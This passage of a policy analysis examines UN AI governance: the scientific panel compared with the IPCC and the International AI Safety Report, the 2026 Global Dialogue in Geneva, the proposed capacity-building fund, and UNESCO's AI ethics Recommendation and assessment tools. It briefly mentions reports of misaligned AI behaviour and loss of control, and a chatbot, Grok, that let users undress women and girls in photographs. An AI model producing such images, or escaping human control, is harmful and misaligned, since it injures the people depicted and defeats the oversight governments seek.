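But Salvaggio overstates how much the report leaves people out. The panel wrote that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". He himself quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. His contrast between engineered and emergent behaviour is also too sharp. Developers choose the training method but not every behaviour a model acquires from it, and regulators need to know about the unintended ones. The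 panel could answer most of his objection by adding developers and their objectives to its definition.

### The climate panel and the International AI Safety Report

Governments have a much larger role in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) than in the UN's AI panel. Scientists assess the evidence, but governments help define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. A plenary of all member states sets its rules on conflicts of interest, review and decision-making.

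This process makes it hard for a government to disown a summary that its own delegates approved, but it also slows the IPCC down and limits its choice of words. An assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. That timetable would be too slow to be useful for frontier AI, because even at the slower rate in the UN panel's report, the length of tasks that agents can complete would double about ten times in six years.

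The UN's AI panel can publish every year, and it produced a brief two months after OpenAI acknowledged the breach. It works this quickly by forgoing the long outside review that catches mistakes and the approval process that commits governments to a text. The United States can therefore dismiss the panel's findings without contradicting anything an American delegate has signed. The panel could regain some authority by publishing its procedures before its next annual report, which is due at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

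Stricter membership rules would also have a drawback. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an expert committee with no direct ties to industry or government. That would have answered the complaint about members from technology companies, but it would also have excluded people who know from their daily work how companies build and test AI systems. The United Nations University (2025) recommended that such bodies use private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest, which is possible only if someone checks members' interests.

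The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, focuses on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. It can therefore examine frontier systems in more depth than the UN panel, which must also cover farming, schools and minority languages. But the panel has a broader membership. The report began with 30 countries and has no mandate from the General Assembly, so most governments had no part in commissioning it.

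The UN panel's report also draws on the Safety Report, citing it for the evidence dilemma, for its point that assurances of safety depend on developers' goodwill, and for its description of misaligned behaviour. Governments should therefore not count a conclusion the two reports share as two independent findings. A minister who thinks Bengio overstates the danger of losing control will not find either report a convincing check on the other.

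## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every government, and to companies, researchers and civil society, but participants do not negotiate. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ended without an agreed text. The Dialogue can change what anyone does only through persuasion, contacts and the agenda it sets for later talks.

### A meeting without negotiations

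The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first were Rein Tammsaar and Egriselda López, the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of two smaller countries as an effort to shift attention away from the Western governments that usually dominate such forums.

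A joint secretariat supports the co-chairs. According to the UN (2026), it consists of the Secretary-General's Executive Office, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), ODET and UNESCO. A year earlier, states had removed the last three names from the draft resolution, but no other UN bodies had comparable staff working on AI policy.

The Assembly gave the Dialogue seven topics, which the co-chairs grouped into four themes, listed by the UN:

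- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- AI divides, including gaps in capacity and the development of open-source software, data and models
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with the compatibility of different countries' rules
- human rights, together with transparency, accountability and human oversight

Safety shared one of the four themes with regulatory compatibility, which is as much a matter of trade policy as of safety. The co-chairs designed the themes carefully to keep the support of all member states, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

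States had considered a declaration but dropped it, probably because it would have needed either unanimous support or a vote, and the United States was already rejecting global governance of AI. A summary that the co-chairs write on their own authority needs neither. The United States could therefore let the Assembly create the forum without a vote, since no American delegate would have to approve the forum's conclusions. Any government can also disown the summary, because none has to approve it.

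Without an agreed text, participants can also describe the result as they like. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the Dialogue "called for" such a system, although the participants had adopted no joint call. The co-chairs' summary, which nobody had negotiated, came out two months later, and by November governments were accusing Russia of quoting it selectively.

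### The consultation before Geneva

Tammsaar said that he and López had worked on the first session for 248 days. More than 40 countries took part in their early consultations, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), an account of a February meeting of diplomats and experts. Governments at the meeting wanted something practical, and the co-chairs hoped to avoid plenaries that consisted only of speeches.

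The co-chairs invited governments, companies, academics, engineers and civil society to send their views, and received at least 1,500 submissions over six months. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Tanner and colleagues report that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

Respondents to this open consultation chose themselves, so they were not a representative sample, and organisations with staff to follow UN processes were more likely to respond. Governments may also be more divided than their combined result suggests. Developing countries are a large majority of UN members, so their answers could put capacity-building first overall even if every rich country ranked it lower.

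Ranking one priority first does not mean rejecting the others. In the early consultations, governments said they did not want to choose between innovation and safety, or between development and human rights. Capacity-building can also serve safety, because a country without trained regulators cannot enforce safety rules. The ranking matters most when money or meeting time is short, and a two-day session leaves little time.

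### Who came and what they said

The UN counts delegations from 163 countries, so at least 30 member states sent nobody, although Guterres told the hall that 193 nations were taking part. Attendance figures vary more. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which describes a conversation with the co-chairs, gives 2,200. Some of the higher figures may include people who registered but did not come, or who were in Geneva for the ITU's AI for Good summit that week.

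The presidents of Estonia and Georgia spoke, as did the head of Libya's Presidential Council and the prime ministers of Luxembourg and Eswatini. China sent its industry minister. A director-general from the European Commission, a senior civil servant, spoke for the EU, although several European countries sent ministers. The United States sent Strickland, the White House adviser. This was low-level representation for the leading AI power, but Nextgov reports that the Trump administration had told officials to leave several other international bodies.

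Strickland emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola, for the European Union, said the political debate on AI was "outpacing the empirical one" and that recent developments at the frontier showed the need to share information quickly. China's minister, Li Lecheng, presented Chinese open-source models such as DeepSeek as a way to lower the cost of AI for everyone. He invited delegates to Shanghai, where China would gather signatures for its own AI organisation later that month. When the UN launched the Dialogue in 2025, Beijing had hoped the Dialogue and the Chinese organisation would reinforce each other, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

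In his speech, Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge for companies. Companies would test their systems for risks to children, under independent oversight, before making them available to children. They would also prevent their systems from generating sexual images of children and connect any child in distress to a person. At the press conference recorded in the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a reporter asked whether the pledge was ready for endorsement. The UN officials spoke warmly of protecting children but named no company and gave no date.

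At the plenary, dozens of ministers read short prepared statements and few responded to one another, which was largely what the co-chairs had feared. Kenya's minister began to explain how the Dialogue could bring other AI forums together, but the United Nations transcript cuts off before he finishes.

### Four areas of convergence

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw views converging:

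1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity instead of relying on access alone.
2. Unequal infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Sustained investment and cooperation are therefore essential.
3. Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
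4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

Developing countries shaped the first two areas most. The Group of 77 (2026) had argued in Geneva that the next divide would be more over the capacity to shape technology than over access to it. The co-chairs adopted this point but did not state who should invest or how much.

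On the third area, the co-chairs wrote only that human rights "must be considered", which is weaker than what the Assembly had adopted in March 2024, when states called on one another to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The speeches help explain the weaker wording. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis published by EJIL: Talk!, found no reference to human rights in the statements of the Group of 77, the Group of Friends, Japan or Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI grounded in human rights law. Uruguay had also delivered the Group of 77's statement, so its own position was evidently stronger than the one it could present for the group.

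In the fourth area, the co-chairs came closer to the European view of the UN than to the Chinese one, because a convening platform brings other institutions together, whereas a "primary channel", China's term, would rank above them.

The word "safety" appears in none of the four areas, although most non-governmental groups had ranked it first. Risks and harm to children appear, but the co-chairs recorded no shared view on testing frontier models or keeping control of them. This is the clearest sign that governments' priorities prevailed over other participants'.

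### What civil society had asked for

Five civil society coalitions published their own account of the session on 31 July, while the co-chairs were still preparing theirs. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they asked the co-chairs to include several demands that are absent from the four areas:

- bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, and systems that meaningfully help someone build biological or chemical weapons
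- a precautionary approach as the baseline for developing and deploying AI
- cooperation on liability, so that people can trace harm to particular design choices and hold companies responsible
- human rights assessments by governments and companies before harm occurs
- recognition of AI's environmental costs, from mining to energy use

Environmental effects are missing even from the first area's list of AI's implications, which follows the wording of the Assembly's resolution.

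The co-chairs had a fair reason to leave some of this out, because they were describing points of agreement, and the coalitions' document mixes what speakers said in Geneva with what the coalitions wanted governments to say. The coalitions also overstated their legal case when they described the 2024 resolution as an explicit call for prohibitions or moratoria, because the Assembly left each government to judge its own systems. They also demanded a ban on AI that enables lethal force, which falls outside the Dialogue's civilian mandate.

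Their complaints about the format are harder to dismiss. They found few chances for governments and other participants to talk directly, and too few women and Indigenous people among the speakers. They wanted confirmed speaker lists, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and help with visas. These requests would cost little to meet, and it will be clear at the second session whether the organisers have acted on them.

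### New York and the review of the Compact

The second session is due to take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the session's co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea.

Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must also lead the talks on "common understandings" that will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

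López and Tammsaar acknowledged in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The divided vote on Russia's draft in November suggests that the differences have not narrowed. The new co-chairs could reach agreement by restating the four areas from Geneva, but that would give governments little from a second year of work.

The Dialogue's future also depends on the review. The Assembly decided that the Dialogue should meet every year but arranged only the 2026 and 2027 sessions. Two weeks after the Geneva session, participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues took this to mean that the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more, while the scientific panel had three years. Even if the mandate continued beyond 2027, a third session had no date or place. Governments that want a third session have a reason to show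 results in New York.

### Talk or influence

One reason to think the forum is mostly talk is its output. When a reporter asked what concrete result to expect, López named the summary and an AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary online platform where governments and others list projects already under way. Neither obliges anyone to act. Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion in which some participants found the Geneva exchanges abstract.

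The best example of changed conduct mentioned at the press conference was unrelated to the Dialogue. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, recalled that the chatbot Grok had let users undress women and girls in photographs. By her account, India refused to allow this in its market, and the feature was soon gone. India could do this alone because its market is enormous, but a small country like Saint Kitts and Nevis could not.

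That difference is also the best argument for the forum. Countries without AI industries have little influence individually, but the Dialogue lets them find allies and press for the same thing. More than one participant in the same discussion saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance. The summary partly supports this view, since two of its four areas are largely about capacity. But so far these governments have set the agenda only for a meeting, and not for the companies and governments that control the chips.

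The Group of 77 would judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. The Dialogue could meet that standard without any frontier developer becoming more careful, so its success might do little for safety.

Analysts disagree about which subject is likely to produce a first commitment. EJIL: Talk! predicts one on access to AI, which fits the UN's work on development. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) singles out the protection of children. Child protection is politically easier because hardly any government will defend harm to children and the cost falls mainly on companies, whereas access needs donors.

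Several results would help to show which view of the Dialogue is right:

| Subject | Mostly talk | Real influence |
|---|---|---|
| Common understandings in 2027 | Governments repeat the four areas from Geneva | Governments agree on a specific practice, such as a common form for reporting AI incidents |
| Child Safety Pledge | Companies praise its aims | Developers publish their child-safety tests and let outsiders check them |
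| Capacity-building | Ministers renew their appeals for support | Donors name amounts, and countries receive computing power or training they requested |
| AI Partnership Hub | Members list projects they had already begun | Partners who met through the hub start a new project |
| Small markets | Governments complain to developers separately | Several governments make the same demand together, and a developer complies |

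Attendance and the number of submissions would show only that people are interested. Even the results in the last column could have other causes, since a developer might publish its child-safety tests because of a lawsuit or a European law. The evidence would be stronger if the developer named the Dialogue as its reason, or if the demand came from a group of countries that had first worked together there.

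## Money and skills for countries without AI industries

Countries without AI industries have so far gained training, advice and contacts from the UN's work on AI, but little money or computing power. The global fund that the Advisory Body recommended in 2024 was still a proposal in November 2026. A network of training centres has made more progress, mainly because governments could join it by nominating existing institutions.

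### What is scarce

Computing power is the most unevenly spread resource. It depends on accelerators (chips that do the many simultaneous calculations AI requires), which need reliable electricity and network connections. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites figures from the International Telecommunication Union on its distribution. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. India has at least five AI computing hubs and Japan at least four, while more than 150 countries have none.

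A country without a hub can rent computing power over the internet, so the count is a better measure of dependence than of access. But renting requires an internet connection, and Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that a third of humanity was offline, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

The shortage of data is largely a matter of language. Developers train models on only a fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. In a brief published on 22 November, the UN's scientific panel said it is valuable for countries to test models in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

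Skills and institutions are harder to count. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, according to Guterres's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). Many countries that have a strategy lack a clear plan for carrying it out. Expertise in frontier AI is even rarer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many rich ones, cannot assess the most capable models.

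Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme told the Geneva Dialogue that AI was entering countries through government purchasing and other suppliers faster than institutions could adapt, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides*. A ministry may therefore depend on an AI system before employing anyone who can check it.

### The global fund

The Advisory Body had wanted $350 million to $1 billion a year, but in the Compact, states asked only for a report on voluntary financing options. Guterres delivered it in July 2025, so the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* lists this step as completed.

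He sorted countries into five tiers, on the reasoning that private investors will pay for AI only where they can expect a return.

| Tier | What a country typically has | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Almost no expertise or usable data, and unreliable electricity and connections | Taxes, aid and charities |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or ministries, and trials in health, schools or farming | Taxes, aid and charities |
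| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-sized computing centres, some start-ups and a strategy in use | Charities, development banks and private partners together |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | National computing platforms, a skilled workforce and wide use of AI | The same mix, with better prospects of private money |
| 4, "AI developers" | The ability to train large models at home | Private investors and lenders |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0 countries. Guterres wanted every country to have a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", meaning enough skills, computing power, data and models to try out AI, regulate it and take part in international talks. He estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said the target was $3 billion, according to the United Nations.

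A summit in Africa had already resolved in early 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund for the continent, but Guterres noted that several such announcements identified no clear source of money. Even if the fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might still get nothing.

A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and other participants would guide the fund. Independent technical panels would assess its investments, and the fund would publish contributions and decisions. It would close once it had met its goals. Guterres did not propose how to divide the committee's seats, though that division would largely determine whether donors or recipients controlled the spending.

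The ideas for raising money are inventive but weak. Under one, large technology companies would donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion in four years, they would have to apply the higher rate to $1.5 trillion of transactions a year, or the lower rate to $7.5 trillion. Guterres pointed to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments impose that charge on passengers, and in almost two decades it has raised less than he wants from voluntary donations in four years.

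Another option is to issue bonds like those that pay for vaccines. Donor governments sign binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges. The money is then available at once, but donors must first promise to pay. Creditors could also cancel a country's debts if it spent an equivalent amount on AI, though that would leave less of the relief for schools and hospitals.

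In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund. The fund was still a proposal in late November, when a summit on AI safety met in Bridgetown, Barbados. The summit urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no pledge.

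The United States has objected to global governance of AI in general, not to the fund by name. President Trump repeated that objection at the General Assembly in September 2026, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Michael Kratsios repeated it at the Security Council the next day, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A fund that trains officials in Malawi would not control anyone's AI, so the United States could pay into it without contradicting itself. But it has shown more interest in selling American systems directly.

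Critics on the other side fear dependence. Tech Policy Press's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* warns that arrangements favouring private investment and cross-border data flows could deepen poorer countries' reliance on infrastructure in the Global North. The fund could have this effect because Guterres suggested that the least equipped countries supplement a little local computing power with cloud services, which would come mostly from foreign companies.

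### What $3 billion would buy

Guterres described the fund's $3 billion target as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true of any company with revenue above $300 billion. The target equals a little over two days of private investment in AI infrastructure at the 2025 rate of nearly $500 billion a year.

If an accelerator costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network equipment, the fund could buy 60,000, or about 650 for each of the 92 member states that the UN classes as vulnerable. The $50,000 is an assumed round number, and actual prices vary with the chip and the size of the order. A university could use 650 accelerators to adapt existing models to local needs, but not to train a frontier model. The purchase would also leave no money for buildings, electricity or staff.

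If the fund instead spent all its money on training, it could pay for 600,000 places at an assumed $5,000 each, or about 6,500 per country. In a small state, that could be enough to train most of the civil service. Some graduates would emigrate, and all would need to update their skills. But accelerators also age, and governments would have to pay to replace them after the fund closed. For the poorest countries, training looks like the better first purchase, because they can rent computing power while they learn how to use it.

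### The capacity network and shared computing

The capacity network is further along than the fund. In 2025 Guterres invited governments to offer national centres for a UN-supported network, and Saudi Arabia and Kenya backed the idea in a joint call at the General Assembly. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists the first 14 countries to nominate institutions. Six are in Africa (Kenya, Rwanda, Ethiopia, Senegal, Guinea and South Africa) and five in Asia (China, India, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia). The others are Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. By July 2026 more than 20 countries had nominated institutions.

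The list includes countries with strong AI sectors, so members could learn a lot from one another. But Slovakia was the only OECD member among the first 14, and the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, was absent. Nominations show that countries are willing to take part, but not what the centres have achieved. Better evidence would be the number of people from other countries a centre had trained, or the hours of computing time it had given them.

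China, which led the Assembly's 2024 resolution on capacity-building, also offers help through the UN. In 2026 it became the host of a new UNESCO institute in Shanghai for education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which gives priority to women and the Global South. UN agencies also run their own training.

Germany's development agency teaches officials from other countries about AI governance. In his 2025 report, Guterres wrote that over 87 per cent of the course's graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". A single official cannot implement a national strategy, so the figure probably refers to something broader, such as having worked on one.

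Some governments get more from companies than from the UN. El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, told the Geneva meeting that his country had made a deal with Google Cloud for classroom software and handed out over 1.2 million laptops and tablets. Another deal, with Elon Musk, provided free AI tutoring from xAI. Ulloa added that pupils in some mountainous areas who could not connect played solitaire on their laptops. Such deals are much faster than a UN fund, but a company can choose its partners and may later change its terms.

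Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed that governments, companies and charities set up shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of accelerator. Countries could take turns using the same equipment, which would leave fewer chips idle, and small states could share scarce engineers. They would first have to agree on where to put the chips, which country's law would protect the data and who would get priority when demand was high.

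In a statement summarised by CADE, the civil society groups Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance proposed a larger project, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory. A central hub would coordinate research centres in different countries and give researchers from developing countries access to public computing power. President Emmanuel Macron of France wants every region to have its own computing power and models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses. Any of these plans would need large and regular contributions, and the UN has not yet secured the start-up money for its own fund.

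### Capacity in exchange for safety commitments

Many of these proposals imply a bargain in which richer countries and companies help poorer countries build capacity, and poorer countries accept common safety rules in return. Camelli and de Mooij come close to stating this bargain when they propose that governments negotiate a single package of two frameworks, one for testing frontier models and one for access to computing power, data and skills. Guterres likewise included support for every country in the safety framework he proposed in Bridgetown.

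Countries accept nuclear inspections in exchange for help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. This is a precedent for the AI fund, but a similar bargain would be weaker for AI because hardly any country that needs the fund could build a frontier model, so its promise not to build a dangerous one would mean little. Developers in the United States and China would have to be the ones to show restraint. They and their governments are also the most likely source of money and chips, so the same parties would have to both supply the resources and accept the limits.

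Poorer countries do have some things to offer:

- They can set conditions for selling AI in their markets. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said a buyer must be able to cut off a model in an emergency as "a condition of the sale". Barbados is too small to insist on this alone, but Caribbean governments could all write it into their contracts.
- They can test models in languages that developers neglect and report the failures they find.
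- They can refuse to host developers who want to avoid another country's rules. This promise will be worth more as capable models become cheaper to build.

Developing countries may still resist donors' conditions. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre asked for the fund, compulsory sharing of technology and national control over training data. It also asked that developing countries help set safety standards and that rules be compatible rather than uniform. Governments that can download a capable Chinese model for free have even less reason to accept strict terms from a donor.

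Whether spreading AI capability makes the world safer depends on which capability is spread. Training regulators and testers reduces risk, especially in the Global South, which the scientific panel found to be disproportionately exposed to misuse of AI. Providing modest amounts of computing power has mixed effects. Engineers who can use it to adapt an open model to Swahili could also remove the model's safeguards, although they could do that on rented chips without the UN's help. Risk would probably rise if many more countries trained frontier models, because more developers would be racing and more governments would have to agree on limits. A $3 billion fund would not bring that about. Regional pools of chips might make supervision easier, because one operator could check who was using them and for what.

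A smaller bargain would be easier to keep. Guterres suggested releasing grants as countries reached agreed milestones, the way the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. One milestone could be a working office that tests AI systems and reports incidents to other governments. The office would be useful to the recipient, and donors could check that it existed.

Some countries cannot yet afford to take part in the talks where governments would discuss such terms. Zambia abstained on Russia's draft for this reason. The Dialogue has no new money from the UN's regular budget, so help with travel depends on donations. Assuming a cost of $5,000 a person, sending two delegates from each of the 92 vulnerable states to New York would cost $920,000, about 0.03 per cent of the fund's target.

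## UNESCO's ethics standard and the UN human rights bodies

Neither UNESCO nor the UN's human rights bodies can punish a government or a company for ignoring their standards on AI. Those standards have changed practice most clearly where a national court or government used them. Elsewhere, the evidence of their effect is mainly completed questionnaires and published reports.

### How governments agreed on the Recommendation

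In March 2020 UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 independent experts to draft a standard on AI ethics. They finished a first version in six weeks, revised it after a public consultation and sent it to governments that September. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), about 300 people representing 102 member states and 49 observers then took part in two formal rounds of negotiations, in April and June 2021. Between the rounds, delegates went through more than 300 amendments in over 40 hours of meetings.

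Russia and Iran wanted to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, and both had reservations about a passage on protecting whistle-blowers. The other delegations kept both passages. Russia did get the text to say that states would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", which several governments thought was already obvious. The addition may have helped keep other parts of the text strong. Delegates agreed not to weaken the requests to businesses too much, partly because the whole text was voluntary.

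Delegates weakened some of the rights language. Earlier wording had described a right to access information and a right to know when an algorithm processes one's data. Delegates removed the word "right" because some governments wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

UNESCO says its General Conference adopted the Recommendation by acclamation on 23 November 2021. The agency often mentions that 193 states adopted it, but these were not the same as the UN's 193 members. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and attended the talks only as an observer.

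### What the Recommendation asks for

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just societies. Its ten more concrete principles cover proportionality, safety, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency, accountability, public literacy, and cooperation among governments, companies and others.

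The longest part contains advice in 11 policy areas, from impact assessment, data and the environment to gender, education, jobs and health. Some of it is specific enough to copy into a law:

- People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and put their case to a member of staff who can correct it.
- Legal responsibility should always rest with people or organisations, and AI systems should not have legal personality. Japan went along with this but thought it unwise to close the discussion.
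- Developers from countries with ethical standards for AI should follow them when they export to countries without any.

The best-known sentence in UNESCO's recommendation is that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. The sentence is weaker than a ban, because its verb is "should", states apply the text voluntarily, and the text defines neither term. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* nevertheless reported it as a ban, and UNESCO itself has since described it as a prohibition. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the members who adopted the recommendation included countries known to use AI for mass surveillance.

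Governments' one firm duty comes from UNESCO's constitution, which requires members to submit each recommendation to their national authorities within a year and report on what they have done about it. A government may ignore the advice on AI but must still report, though a late or empty report brings no penalty beyond embarrassment. Azoulay promised to ask members for regular reports, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*.

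Russia objected even to the part on monitoring, arguing that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Other governments disagreed, but they had already decided that UNESCO would help only "interested" members assess themselves.

### From questionnaire to policy

UNESCO developed two tools for putting the Recommendation into practice. The first assesses a country, and UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) sets out the steps:

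1. A government asks to take part, or UNESCO selects the country after consulting its field offices. UNESCO seeks support from senior politicians so that ministries will cooperate.
2. UNESCO and the government form a national team of officials, academics, civil society groups and companies. An independent consultant or research organisation usually does most of the work.
3. The team answers questions about law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technology. It finds out, for example, whether the government tells people when an AI system makes decisions about them, whether the national AI strategy has a budget, and how far away the nearest data centre is.
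4. The team may hold a workshop halfway through to deal with missing information. At a final workshop it presents a draft report to a wider group.
5. UNESCO publishes the country report with a roadmap, which suggests laws and institutions to create or strengthen. The country can repeat the exercise later to measure its progress.

UNESCO does not rank countries, and each government has seats on the team that assesses it. These arrangements make it easier for a government to admit weaknesses but remove most of the pressure to fix them.

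The method was in use in 58 countries in September 2024, according to a presentation published by the Asian Development Bank (ADB, 2024), and in more than 70 by November 2025, according to UNESCO (2025). Both figures include unfinished assessments.

Chile was one of the first countries to finish, in 2023. Its team found that ministries coordinated poorly on data quality and sharing. The country had no policy on AI and the environment, and officials lacked information on how technology affected children, women and sexual minorities. In May 2024 the government updated its national AI policy and sent Congress a bill that sorts AI systems by risk and would ban the most dangerous uses. UNESCO attributed both the policy update and the bill to its recommendations.

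The order of events supports UNESCO's account, but Chile already had an AI policy from 2021, and the bill's risk categories closely resemble those in the EU's AI Act. The assessment probably influenced a reform that Chile would have attempted in some form anyway. Chile's case is still the best kind of evidence available for the method, because the government acted soon after learning what it lacked.

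Many of the findings from other countries are about development more than ethics. In South Africa, 15 per cent of people had basic computer skills, compared with a global average of about 44 per cent. In Kenya, 17 per cent of the rural population had internet connections, compared with 44 per cent in cities. Governments could have found many such figures in existing statistics, and UNESCO instructs teams in its manual to start from public data where they can. Findings that required asking several ministries the same question, like Chile's, are more useful.

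### Checking a single AI system

The second tool, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), is for officials who buy AI systems. It asks them to start the assessment before they choose a supplier. They describe the system and its purpose, explain why a simpler method would not be enough, and check whether anyone could adapt the system for social scoring or mass surveillance. They also decide who is responsible for what and plan how to consult the people the system will affect.

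For each of UNESCO's principles, the officials then list the existing safeguards and the harms that might still occur. They rate each harm by its severity, reach and likelihood, and by how far it could be remedied. They also list the events that would make them stop the system immediately. They revisit the assessment regularly after launch, and UNESCO encourages governments to publish it.

Buyers often cannot answer technical questions about training data or testing, so UNESCO suggests sending those questions to the companies bidding for the contract. A weakness is that the bidders then assess their own products, but the buyer can make their answers terms of the contract, which a court can enforce. Such terms are probably the most practical way to give a voluntary UNESCO standard legal force.

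Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, a case study written with help from AI, describes trials in three countries. Bogotá's city government assessed Chatico, a chatbot that answers residents' questions, and found practical problems with the chatbot's governance and handling of personal data. Five public bodies in Peru and a private company in Paraguay also tried the tool. Participants said it had started new conversations about responsible AI in their organisations. The published record does not show whether Bogotá or any other participant changed a system as a result. UNESCO changed the tool after participants asked for plainer language and an interactive version.

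No published evaluation appears to compare countries or agencies that used these tools with similar ones that did not. UNESCO may also struggle to learn from one. The Joint Inspection Unit (2026), the UN's inspectorate, found that UNESCO's evaluation practices had improved but that it did not yet use the findings systematically in its planning.

### The American withdrawal

The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and announced about two years later that it would leave again (Michigan Public, 2025). The State Department accused the agency of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes". The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025), and the country remains a full member until then.

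The US withdrawal from UNESCO will barely change the Recommendation's legal effect. American companies never had to follow it, and the US government had no part in adopting it. The United States will no longer have to report to UNESCO, and UNESCO will lose about 8 per cent of its budget. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) argues that the country also gives up a role in future international discussions of education, culture and science. Experts cited by Axios expect China to gain influence.

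The readiness assessments are fairly well protected from the loss of American dues because donors pay for many of them separately. UNESCO lists 24 countries funded by Japan, 18 by the European Commission and 15 by the Patrick McGovern Foundation, an American charity, for a total of 57 if no country appears twice. The assessments are therefore more vulnerable to funding cuts by Japan or the European Commission than to cuts by the US government.

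### What the human rights bodies can demand

UNESCO's negotiators considered citing reports by several UN human rights experts in the standard's preamble, including one from 2018 on freedom of expression and two from 2020 on racism. To keep the text short, they moved the list to an annex of the report of their meeting, though Iran wanted it deleted. They kept a list of human rights treaties, which matter more because they bind the states that have joined them.

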